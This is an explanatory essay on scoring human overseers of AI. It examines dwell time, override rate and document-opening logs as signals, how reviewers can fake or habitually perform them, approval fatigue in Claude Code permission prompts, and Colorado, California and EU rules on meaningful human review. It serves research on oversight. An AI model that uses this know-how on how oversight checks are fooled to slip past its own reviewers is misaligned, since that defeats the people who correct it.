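# Do overseers of AI learn to perform engagement once their oversight is scored?

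## What does it mean to score the people who oversee AI?

Human oversight of AI means having people watch what an AI system produces or does, and correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Hospitals, welfare agencies and software companies rely on it, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems the act classes as high-risk. The people who do this work are called overseers or reviewers, and the organisation that uses the AI system and employs or hires them is the deployer. Most of the work happens on a screen, so it leaves records, and regulators, deployers and vendors have begun to treat those records as evidence that the oversight is real. Scoring overseers means judging them, or the deployer, by these records.

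### One officer and one log

A benefits agency might use software to look for fraud. The software recommends suspending a claimant's payments or leaving them alone, and an officer confirms or reverses the recommendation. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on AI in American public benefits, places such yes/no approval at the simple end of a range that runs to much more interactive arrangements. A wrong decision can do serious harm. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) recounts how government agencies using fraud-detection algorithms have wrongly accused thousands of people, some of whom went bankrupt or lost their jobs.

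A person with the right papers could find some of these errors. Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) describes an earlier Michigan system, MiDAS, that averaged an applicant's entire income instead of using individual paychecks. The averaging created discrepancies, which the system flagged as fraud. An officer who compared the payslips with the claim could have seen that the averaging had caused the discrepancy.

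Part of such an officer's morning might leave a log like this one (the entries are invented):

| Case | AI recommendation | Appeared | Decided | Documents opened | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suspend | 09:02:10 | 09:02:31 | None | Suspend |
| 2 | Suspend | 09:02:33 | 09:07:45 | Payslips, bank statement | Keep paying |
| 3 | Keep paying | 09:07:47 | 09:07:58 | None | Keep paying |
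| 4 | Suspend | 09:08:00 | 09:12:20 | Payslips | Suspend |

Commercial tools already collect much of this. *Understand the results of a human evaluation job*, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) guide for customers who have people rate AI outputs, lists fields for the worker's identity, when they accepted and submitted a task, and how many seconds it took. AWS also documents a field in a separate human-review tool that records why the software sent a case to a person.

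The invented log has no column for whether the officer was right. Nobody knows that at 09:12, and often nobody finds out later.

### Why presence is not enough

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It has two parts, monitoring and intervening, and is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that definition, an officer who misses every error is ineffective, even if the log shows that they opened every document.

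*Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, gives three conditions for effective oversight: enough control over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, and intentions that fit the role. An officer can sit at the desk all day and still lack any one of these. The agency might not let junior staff reverse a suspension, the payslips might be in another database, or a manager might count cases per hour. Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward quick acceptance among the things that undermine oversight. They also warn of an illusion of control, where an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Oversight rules themselves often seem to have this fault. The researcher Ben Green compared 41 government oversight policies with research on how people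 work with computers. According to the summary in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), he concluded that people generally could not perform the functions the policies assigned to them.

Two further problems affect even a well-equipped officer. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's advice, even when other information points to a mistake. Approval fatigue sets in when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term to describe users of Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, which by default asked for permission before it ran commands.

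Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. An experiment in the same article provides stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters swapped a clearly dangerous command into one permission prompt. Of 1,053 paid testers, 13.6% caught it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these numbers to argue for its own automated replacement for the prompts, and the testers had no project of their own at risk. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, so a general sense of being watched was not enough to keep them alert. Users of the same product reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that the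 problem lies largely in small, constantly repeated prompts.

### Three signals and what people read into them

A behavioural signal is a logged record of how the overseer acted, rather than whether the decision was correct. Three of these signals matter most here.

Dwell time is the time between a case appearing on the overseer's screen and the overseer's decision. In the log above it ranges from 11 seconds to 5 minutes and 12 seconds. People who use the measure take a long dwell time as a sign that the officer had time to think, and a very short one as a sign that the officer cannot have read much. How to interpret a long time depends on when the clock starts. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents, and measured the hours from the submission of a change to its review. The median rose from 3.9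 hours in the reviewers' earlier work to 13.5 hours in their later work. The reviewers also wrote fewer comments as they gained experience, and Yu and colleagues think the extra hours were mostly waiting in a queue. Dwell time leaves out the queue, but it still includes any breaks the officer takes while a case is on the screen.

Override rate is the share of cases in which the overseer's decision departs from the AI's output: one in four in the log. People read it as a sign of independence. It mixes two very different things, however. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the catch rate (the share of the AI's errors that the overseer detects and, let us assume, corrects), and *f* the share of correct outputs that the overseer overrides anyway. Each of those last cases is a false override. Then

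override rate = *c* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*)

Suppose the AI errs in 50 of 1,000 cases. A perfect reviewer overrides those 50 and nothing else. A reviewer who overrides 50 cases at random catches two or three errors and makes about 47 false overrides. Both have an override rate of 5%.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and test software, holds that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its work. That is right over a long enough run but can be unfair over a short one: if the AI errs once in a hundred cases, a batch of fifty contains no errors about 60% of the time. Frequent correction doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, so *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends that whoever checks correction rates and review times also look at individual cases.

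Evidence-opening is a logged click showing that the overseer opened the documents or data behind an AI output. The officer did this in two of the four cases. The click is evidence that the officer looked past the recommendation, and looking at the payslips is almost essential for catching an error like the one in MiDAS. But the software records only that a file was opened, not whether anyone read it or compared it with anything.

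### Watching for change

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose using all three signals to detect when oversight is weakening. Their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that overseeing AI agents erodes the skills and attention the job needs. The remedies it lists include what they call behavioural monitoring.

Their signatures are patterns in how a person reviews, rather than minimum thresholds. The time-based signature appears when reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or when review time doesn't grow as the agent's work becomes more complex. The override signature appears when the reviewer disagrees with the agent less over time or as the work becomes more complex. The evidence-seeking signature, which Mitchell and colleagues propose as new, concerns whether the reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise. For the benefits officer,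 this would mean comparing a routine address change with the suspension of a family's only income. An officer who spends 40 seconds on each gives more cause for concern than one who spends 10 seconds on the first and five minutes on the second.

This design is better than a fixed threshold because it lets reviewers handle easy cases quickly, but it is untested. The paper assembles mechanisms from earlier research and does not try the signatures out on reviewers. The study of code reviewers suggests the signatures would be hard to apply. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% between the earlier and later halves of each reviewer's work, which fits the override signature, but elapsed time also rose, which does not fit the time-based one. Yu and colleagues consider whether the reviewers had learned a justified trust, were struggling with a backlog, or had slipped into habit. They lean towards habit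 under a growing workload, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But they had no direct measure of whether the agents' code had improved, which would have made more approval reasonable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly notes that software practitioners may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, without trusting the agent more.

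Mitchell and colleagues warn that the behavioural monitoring they propose is workplace surveillance, and that an employer can use data collected to support oversight for other purposes, such as performance evaluation. They also warn that it is subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target. They leave open how best to weigh these drawbacks. They also recommend rewarding high-quality oversight, which makes the Goodhart problem hard to avoid, because anyone who gives the reward needs some way to judge quality.

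### Three uses of the same log

How much these warnings matter depends on what someone does with the log.

The mildest use of a score is to find problems in a workflow. The agency notices that officers rarely open bank statements, finds that opening one takes six clicks, and fixes the screen. No one's pay or reputation depends on the score, and an officer who wants a better screen has good reason not to open statements just to raise it.

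To manage a worker, a supervisor attaches the figure to a name. The supervisor then compares officers, questions the one with the shortest dwell times, and perhaps decides on a bonus or a dismissal. No technical barrier stops a figure collected for diagnosis from being used this way, since the worker's ID is already in the file. Officers who expect this to happen may well start to behave as though it already had.

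Certification is any use of a measure to decide whether oversight meets a legal, contractual or professional requirement. Here the deployer is being judged. An agency might show its logs to an auditor to keep a contract, or to a regulator where legal duties depend on how far a human took part in the decision, as they can in Colorado. The deployer can also raise the numbers in ways no single officer can. It can lock the approve button for 60 seconds, or require a click on each document before the button works. Either change would raise the whole office's figures by the next morning without changing how any officer thinks about a claim. A deployer that needs good figures is likely to demand them from its officers, and certification then becomes worker management as well.

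Langer and colleagues propose separate measures for the organisation, the oversight personnel, and the AI system with and without oversight. A log of clicks and time spent is a measure of the personnel. Using it to certify the organisation requires inferring from how people acted whether the arrangement reduces harm.

### Performed engagement

*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, distinguishes ceremonial review, or formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer actively questions the evidence and reasoning. If an officer confirms a suspension in four seconds with no file open, anyone with the log can see that the review was ceremonial. Performed engagement is harder to spot. It means producing the signals of review, deliberately or by habit, without the judgment that others take them to show.

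People can check an AI's work and still miss its mistakes, even when nobody is scoring their oversight. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI agent, and in some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. Of 71 such tasks, participants carried out at least one check beyond the compulsory tests in 65 and fixed the defect in 28. The checks were often generic, such as rerunning the example they already had or asking the agent to review its own work. In one task, the code ignored refunds. Participants could expose the fault by entering a charge and an equal refund, which left a balance other than zero, but not by testing a cancelled charge, although that also looks diligent. So an auditor who finds many checks but few caught defects cannot conclude that scoring caused the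 gap, or that anyone was pretending.

To show that scoring caused reviewers to perform engagement, a study would have to compare reviewers before and after scoring began, ideally alongside similar unscored reviewers, with an independent measure of the errors they caught. No known study has done this with overseers of AI who face certification. Such a study would also have to distinguish between three kinds of behaviour that can leave similar logs.

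One possibility is deliberate faking. The officer knows that the agency flags any review under 60 seconds, so he opens the payslips, looks at his phone and confirms at 63. Dwell times that bunch just above the threshold would suggest this, as would files that are opened and closed within a second. Neither is conclusive, because a confirm button that stays locked for a set time makes honest officers' times bunch too. The evidence would be stronger if the pattern vanished when officers believed the logging was off, or if they described the trick in confidential interviews.

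Habit formed under a target involves no intent to deceive. The officer began by reading the payslips because the agency required it. After thousands of cases, she opens, scrolls through and closes them by routine, and sincerely believes that she checks them. The routine would probably set in gradually, outlast the target for a while, and come with poor recall of what the documents contained. Asking her would reveal little about whether she still reads them. Some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed knew when they were skipping the evaluation, while another said that, when busy, they might not notice. In the experiment, participants who had missed a defect rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases.

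In the remaining kind, the officer makes a real effort but shifts it towards whatever the agency counts. The officer reads the payslips carefully because opening them earns credit, and stops telephoning claimants because the software does not log calls. This is a borderline case under the definition because the officer still exercises judgment, but the log makes the examination of the whole case look more thorough than it is. The officer would catch more of the errors that show up in the payslips and fewer of those that only a phone call would reveal. The overall catch rate could stay level and hide both changes, so a test would need known errors of each type, including planted errors, which are mistakes put into the queue on purpose.

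## Who uses these records, and what depends on them?

The main laws on human review in Colorado, California, the European Union and the United Kingdom set no minimum dwell time or target override rate. But several make a deployer's duties depend on whether a person really took part in a decision, and a deployer that has to prove this will use whatever records it has. Colorado gives the most detailed list of what can count as proof, and that list is close to the three signals.

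### Colorado's presumption

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law in May 2026, regulates software that processes personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations and other outputs that help make decisions about people. It covers decisions in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits, with long lists of exceptions. The fraud software in the benefits example might be exempt, because the act excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology. The act would more typically cover a tool that recommends whether someone qualifies for benefits.

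Most of the act's duties, including those described here, apply only if the software "materially influences" the decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. If it does, the deployer must tell people that it uses the software. It must also send anyone it turns down an explanation within 30 days, including what part the software played. That person can then have wrong data corrected and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision.

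*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article about recruitment, quotes the rules that Colorado's attorney general adopted on 19 November. Under these rules, the state presumes that software materially influenced a decision if it produced a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer looked at that output before or during the decision. The burden is then on the deployer, which can rebut the presumption with evidence about how the decision was made. The table lists the grounds for rebuttal that Staney reports beside the records a deployer is most likely to have.

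| Ground for rebuttal | Closest record | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review of substantial information other than the AI output | Evidence-opening | Whether the person read the documents or used them |
| The time reasonably necessary for that review | Dwell time | Whether the person spent the time on the case |
| A decision inconsistent with the output | Override | Whether the override was correct |
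| Authority to conduct one's own review | Job description | Whether managers tolerate its use |
| Expertise in the subject | Qualifications, training records | Whether the person applied it to this case |

The match is close but not exact. The grounds Staney quotes do not mention clicks or seconds. The time ground is about how much time the person had available, and a staffing plan that gives each recruiter twenty applications a day might prove that better than a log of how long each application stayed on the screen. The override ground appears to concern the decision in dispute. If an employer rejected a candidate whom the software had also ranked low, showing that its recruiters overrode the software in 8% of other cases would probably help little. But a deployer still has good reason to offer the log, because it already exists, covers every case, and produces a figure.

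The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the rebuttal fails. A manager who opened all the work samples, skimmed two of them and then hired the top name would be harder to judge, because the log would be much the same as the careful manager's.

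### What changed between August and November

In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) had proposed two standards for comment. Neither mentioned time. Under both, the presumption arose only if the AI output was consistent with the final decision, so a reviewer who overrode the software never triggered it.

The candidate standards differed in how much an AI output could influence a decision before the duties applied. Standard 1 exempted an output only if its effect was trivial. Standard 2 was more lenient to deployers, because an output could count as minor if other information played a significantly larger role. Standard 1 also accepted evidence that Standard 2 did not list, a record showing that the decision-maker had made an independent judgment before the AI output became available. This evidence depends on the order of events. If a manager writes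 down her choice at 10:00 and the software first shows her its score at 10:05, the score cannot have shaped what she wrote, however long her review took.

By October the department had chosen Standard 2 and kept the requirement that output and outcome agree. Crenshaw (2026) criticised that requirement on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Crenshaw argued that the presumption would apply even when a trained reviewer reached the same conclusion as the software on independent grounds, so the rule would penalise accuracy and weaken the incentive to have people review anything.

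This objection is logically sound, but it overstates the damage. If the software errs in 5% of cases, a perfect reviewer agrees with it in the other 95%, and the presumption would have applied to all of those. It would have applied far less often to a reviewer who disagreed at random half the time. But a presumption only requires the deployer to produce evidence, and a reviewer who read the file should have some.

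Under the adopted wording that Staney quotes, seeing the output is enough to raise the presumption, even if the reviewer doesn't agree with it. Disagreement now counts as evidence against influence, and the reasonable-time ground is new. This treats accurate reviewers better than the earlier drafts did, but it still favours disagreement. A reviewer who agrees with the software has to show how they reached their decision, while one who disagrees already has some evidence.

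### The second review

The same question arises when a rejected applicant asks for a human to reconsider. The Colorado General Assembly defined meaningful human review as review by someone with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained, consider the available relevant primary evidence, have enough information to understand the output, and "not default to the system output".

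The last condition is hard to prove for a reviewer who agrees with the system. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* provided that a full reversal of the original decision "indicates that human review was meaningful". It had no matching provision for upheld decisions, although it allowed reviewers to uphold them. In one example, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer finds that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was too low, and confirms the refusal without going through the underlying evidence. Nothing in the draft makes that review defective, but the reviewer has less written evidence that it was meaningful than a colleague who reversed a refusal by mistake.

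The draft also listed the records that a deployer would have to keep of each such review:

- the reviewer's identity, authority and training
- timestamps
- the primary evidence available to the reviewer
- the reviewer's access to information about the software's purpose, limits, inputs and main factors
- whether the reviewer approved, modified or overrode the output
- a written justification

Two of the three signals are there in substance. The third is nearly there, but a record of the evidence *available* to a reviewer would look the same whether the reviewer opened all of it or none. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed in October, proposed records of what reviewers actually considered. Software can partly show this by logging which files a reviewer opens. A written reason that refers to something in the file is better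 evidence, and the draft did require reasons specific to the evidence. Whatever the final documentation rule says, the act itself requires deployers to keep for three years the records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance.

Some of the draft's other requirements did not involve a log. Wherever feasible, the reviewer had to be someone who had neither made the original decision nor worked under the person who had. Senior managers were not allowed to steer the reviewer, and the deployer had to protect the reviewer from retaliation. The draft also banned AI assistance in the review, and Staney reports that the adopted rules keep this ban. These conditions are expensive to meet, and a reviewer cannot meet them by waiting longer or clicking more.

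Crenshaw argues that the rules on second reviews go beyond the statute, which Crenshaw reads as requiring only a trained reviewer with authority to override. This reading omits half of the act's definition, which also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output. A job title and a training certificate can prove authority and training, but they cannot prove that the reviewer met these other two duties.

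### What is in force

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Staney describes the rules as adopted but not yet final. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and it creates no new right for individuals to sue. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, the deployer normally gets 60 days to fix it, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

Enforcement is also on hold. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the 2024 law that the new act replaces, and the hold ordered in that case on 27 April covers replacement legislation passed in this year's session (US District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026). The hold lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to make that request, so its deadline is 17 December if 19 November counts as final adoption.

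Accounts differ on how widely the hold applies. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) says in general terms that alleged violations up to the end of the 14 days are safe from penalties and investigation, which would make the hold an amnesty for that period and not merely a delay. The Denver Gazette's *Finger pushing* adds that the motion behind the order included a promise not to enforce the law against xAI in particular, which leaves some doubt about whether everyone else is protected. The law firm Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* quotes a broader statement in the motion that the attorney general did not intend to enforce the law or any replacement until the rulemaking was over. That assurance ends before the court's order does.

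So nobody in Colorado has yet won or lost a case because of a review log. Staney still advises employers not to wait, because few of them have any record of how their recruiters reach decisions. Recruiting firms have long measured how fast recruiters work, and the software was supposed to make them faster. Staney also cites a JobAssist survey of nearly 5,000 workers. Among those who use several AI systems, 59% said that delegating to and managing those systems had become a meaningful part of the job, but only 24% said it appeared in their job description or performance goals. Formal targets for overseeing AI would be new to most of them.

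### California and Europe

California's rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, reward human involvement even more directly. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*, they apply only to technology that substantially replaces human decision-making. Technology does this only if the business uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, examine it along with any other information relevant to the case, and have the power to make or change the decision based on that examination. A business whose reviewers meet all three requirements is outside the rules for that decision. Mondaq's *CCPA Finalizes Rules on Implicit Bias Risks, Cyber Security Audits* warns that nominal review is not enough. The test includes neither review time nor disagreement with the output, so evidence-opening is the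 signal that fits it best.

European data protection law works in a similar way. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that are based solely on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a person. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, that person's involvement must be more than a token gesture, and they must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, comes closest to using a behavioural signal. It warns in its guidance on AI that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely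 automated. A low override rate is therefore a ground for suspicion, but a reviewer can answer it with other evidence.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the GDPR test to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown the employees' part to be much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge they had. Long dwell times would not have shown that either. The ruling carries more weight than any guidance because it is binding law applied to particular facts. It shows how a company can fail to prove real review, but gives little indication of how much proof would be enough.

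The EU's AI Act mostly regulates what overseers are able to do. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. An overseer could have all of this and never override an output. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and benefits. European standards bodies have been drafting a standard that covers human oversight. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the act,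 so if Europe adopts numerical thresholds, they could well come through such a standard.

### Who gains from a good-looking log

Reviewers have the simplest interest in these records. If the log shows reasonable review times, opened files and a few overrides, their supervisor won't ask questions. Reviewers need that protection most when they have too many cases to review properly.

The deployer's gain is legal as well as reputational. Suppose a Colorado employer uses scoring software and rejects 1,000 applicants. If it cannot rebut the presumption, it owes 1,000 explanations, and any of those applicants may ask for a human review that the employer must finish within 45 days. It owes none of these if it can rebut the presumption in every case. Perversely, an applicant can lose the right to a second review when a recruiter followed the steps of the first without really considering the application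 but left a log good enough to persuade.

Business groups have asked for a test that is easy to pass. In September the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* called for "objective indicators" of meaningful human involvement. The indicators it suggested were the authority to review relevant information, to consider additional factors, and to approve, modify or reject a recommendation. All of these describe what a person is permitted to do, so an employer can establish them for every future decision in a single policy document. Crenshaw's October comment came somewhat closer to describing what the person actually does, because it included independent review of relevant information. Businesses do need to know in advance what will satisfy the attorney general, though, and a vague standard would hurt careful firms too.

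Vendors can sell the logging, which is easy to add to a review tool that already records when a worker accepts and submits a task. In Colorado, vendors of the decision software can also benefit from their customers' logs. The act requires developers to supply documentation for software that materially influences decisions, and it limits their liability for unlawful discrimination to decisions that their software materially influenced. A customer's log that shows independent human judgment can therefore protect the company that built the software.

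A certifying auditor whom the deployer chooses and pays has a commercial reason not to fail the client, and checking a log takes much less work than reviewing a sample of decisions from scratch. The attorney general has no client to please but has limited money and staff. For the 2026–27 fiscal year, the Colorado General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the act, assuming the work would need an additional two-fifths of a full-time post. With so little staff time for the whole state, the department will probably have to judge most reviews by the paperwork deployers send it.

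## How well do the signals track judgment before anyone is scored on them?

Colorado's attorney general will have to infer from paperwork whether reviewers really considered their cases. That inference can fail even when nobody has tried to make the record look better. The starting point matters because a signal that carries little information before it is rewarded has little information to lose afterward. Some of the evidence comes from people who review software output. Much of the rest comes from people who take tests or read X-rays, whose work only partly resembles an overseer's.

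### Decisions that come too fast

Researchers in educational testing have studied dwell time for nearly three decades. Many large tests have no consequences for the people who take them, and some test-takers stop trying and click through to the end, which researchers call rapid guessing. NCME's *Understanding and Mitigating the Impact of Low Effort* (2025), slides from an American association of measurement specialists, describes such test-takers as right no more often than chance. An overseer's decisions do have consequences, but Wise (2017), in *Rapid‐guessing behavior*, reports that very short response times indicate disengagement in high-stakes tests too.

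The usual method sets a minimum time for each question. Any answer below the minimum counts as a guess and any answer above it counts as engaged, with no category for partial effort. Each person's effort score is their share of engaged answers. But some honest answers are quick and some guesses are slow. Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026) simulated this overlap in *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions*. Their thoughtless guesses centred on about 0.09 seconds, guesses after a quick glance on about 0.67 seconds, and engaged answers on about 1.8 seconds. A minimum high enough to catch most guesses made after a glance also catches some answers from people who knew the answer. In an earlier experiment with two-choice questions, methods of this kind misclassified between 8.0% and 16.4% of responses. In the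 simulation, they mistook guesses for engaged answers more often than the reverse.

Except at the extremes, the time spent on an answer is a poor guide to whether it is right. *Identifying Disengaged Responding in Multiple-Choice Items* (Welling, Gnambs and Carstensen, 2023) analysed a reading test that 1,932 people from a German student cohort took online without supervision. A statistical model sorted their answers into engaged and disengaged. The disengaged answers took 14 seconds on average and 19% were right, while the engaged ones took 30 seconds and 60% were right. Part of that gap comes from the model, which used time to sort the answers and assumed that guessers would be right a quarter of the time. Across all answers, the correlation between time spent (on a logarithmic scale) and a correct answer was only 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

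A very low cut-off for review time avoids most false accusations but flags very few people. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) examined 77,949 changes that developers had merged into public software projects. It found 509 approvals that came faster than anyone could have read the change, or about one for every 153 changes. That figure is small even though Reviewsaur has an interest in finding careless review, since it sells a tool that quizzes reviewers before they approve code. The report's headline figure is that 62% of approvals came without a comment, but Reviewsaur points out that some of those reviewers may have discussed the code in a chat or in person.

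Even a decision made too quickly for reading can contain some judgment if the reviewer is an expert and the case is a picture. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer*, report that radiologists can detect abnormality in a mammogram at better than chance levels after a momentary glimpse. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk*, experts did not do markedly better with unlimited time than with half a second. However, these were general impressions of abnormality and a poor substitute for a proper reading. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists gave half-second impressions of the same mammograms on two occasions, and only 13 were consistent enough between occasions to meet the paper's minimum standard.

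A benefits officer has no equivalent of the glimpse, because nobody can tell from the general look of a payslip that software has averaged the wrong months. She might still decide well in three seconds if, for example, the software has flagged a claimant she cleared the day before. So a time too short for reading the file is good evidence that she did not read it on that occasion, but somewhat weaker evidence that she had no grounds for her decision.

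### Decisions that take a long time

The same testing research offers much less help with slow answers, because response time alone cannot distinguish thinking from distraction. NCME notes that a person making little effort may take a very long time over a question, and Welling and colleagues list slow, disengaged answers among the cases that a time threshold gets wrong.

Time does matter to the quality of the work. Health Imaging describes an experiment in which five radiologists read sets of 12 abdominal scans, first at their usual pace and then at twice that speed. Four of the five made more mistakes at the faster speed. The five together made 16 major misses in 60 fast readings, against 6 in 60 at normal speed. The difference is large, but five readers are very few, and Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* cautions against generalising from studies of this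 size to all radiology practices.

Yet the time radiologists spend on scans in ordinary work does not predict their mistakes. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* reports a comparison of scans whose reports contained errors with control scans. The 27 CT scans with errors had taken 25.8 minutes on average, and the controls 25.0. For X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the samples were too small to rule out a modest effect.

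These two results are compatible. In the experiment, the researchers changed the pace and kept the difficulty of the scans similar. In ordinary work, difficult scans probably take longer and lead to more mistakes, which would hide any benefit of the extra minutes. The same would happen with difficult cases in a benefits office. For the "reasonable time" ground in Colorado's rules, this evidence supports asking whether reviewers were given enough time. It gives very little support for assuming that the longer of two logged reviews was better.

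A long look can even be a sign that a judgment is wrong. Eye tracking records where a person's gaze rests and for how long, so it is a much finer measure than the time a case spends on a screen. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of research on detecting lung cancer, reports that when readers missed a nodule they had looked at, their gaze had rested on it for an average of 3.10 seconds. In one of the studies it covers, every "no nodule" decision that took more than three seconds was wrong. The review warns against generalising from that single study, but the result is plausible, since a reader may look longer at something because it seems odd and then dismiss it.

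More time also doesn't help a reviewer who doesn't know what to look for. In the mammogram research, people without training performed at chance whether they had half a second or no time limit.

Research findings about response time on tests depend on test-takers ignoring the clock, a condition that oversight may not meet. *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing* describes the automatic recording of response times by computers as an advantage because it reduces the worry that people behave differently when someone is observing them. That advantage is lost if people watch the clock, and an officer who knows that 60 seconds is the minimum has a reason to do so.

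### Overrides and the AI's error rate

The override rate also works better in one direction than in the other, but the turning point depends on how often the AI is wrong. Every error that the overseer catches adds to the override rate, and false overrides can only raise it further. It follows that

catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ AI error rate

If the software is wrong in 10% of cases and an officer overrides 3%, she catches at most 30% of its errors, however good her reasons. If she overrides 10% or more, she might be catching every error or none. If the software is wrong in only 1% of cases, an override rate of 3% gives no reason for concern. A deployer that doesn't know the error rate can't tell which of these situations it is in. To find out, it needs an independent check on the cases, such as a second review or planted errors.

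In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) were able to make such a check because of a technical fault in a risk-scoring tool. The tool was used at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, it showed the workers a risk score from 1 to 20. The highest-risk cases also carried a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated. The fault fed the tool some wrong inputs, so some of the displayed scores were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and could see which ones had been wrong.

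The call workers overrode 34% of the labels that marked a case as mandatory to investigate, and 43% of the labels that were mistaken. They were better at noticing when the tool had underestimated a risk. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of the underestimated ones for investigation, against about 30% of the others. They had mostly chosen well, judging by what social workers did after visiting the families. The social workers opened a case or provided services more than half the time when the score had been too low, against 15% of the time for the other cases in that range.

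This is good evidence that overrides can reflect real judgment when nobody rewards them. Overriding a mandatory label even took extra effort, since the workers had to persuade a supervisor. But an auditor who saw only that they overrode 34% of mandatory labels could not have told whether they had chosen the mistaken ones. The share of all calls that the workers sent for investigation would not have helped the auditor either, because it stayed at about 45% before and after the tool arrived, even though the tool changed which calls they sent.

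The result generalizes only to a limited extent. The workers followed the mistaken mandatory labels more than half the time, and below the highest scores they showed little sign of noticing overestimates. The recalculated score is also only what the tool should have displayed, not a measure of whether a child was actually safe. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe it helped that the workers could still see the original records and had learned to decide without a score. An officer who has always worked with the software might do worse. Because the study looked back at past decisions, it could not test which of these conditions mattered.

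### When doctors ignore warnings

Hospitals have studied overrides for longer than most users of AI have. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and dangerous combinations of drugs, and a doctor who prescribes the drug anyway has overridden the alert. Most of these systems follow fixed rules and would not count as AI today, but the doctor, like an overseer of AI, has to either accept the output or go against it.

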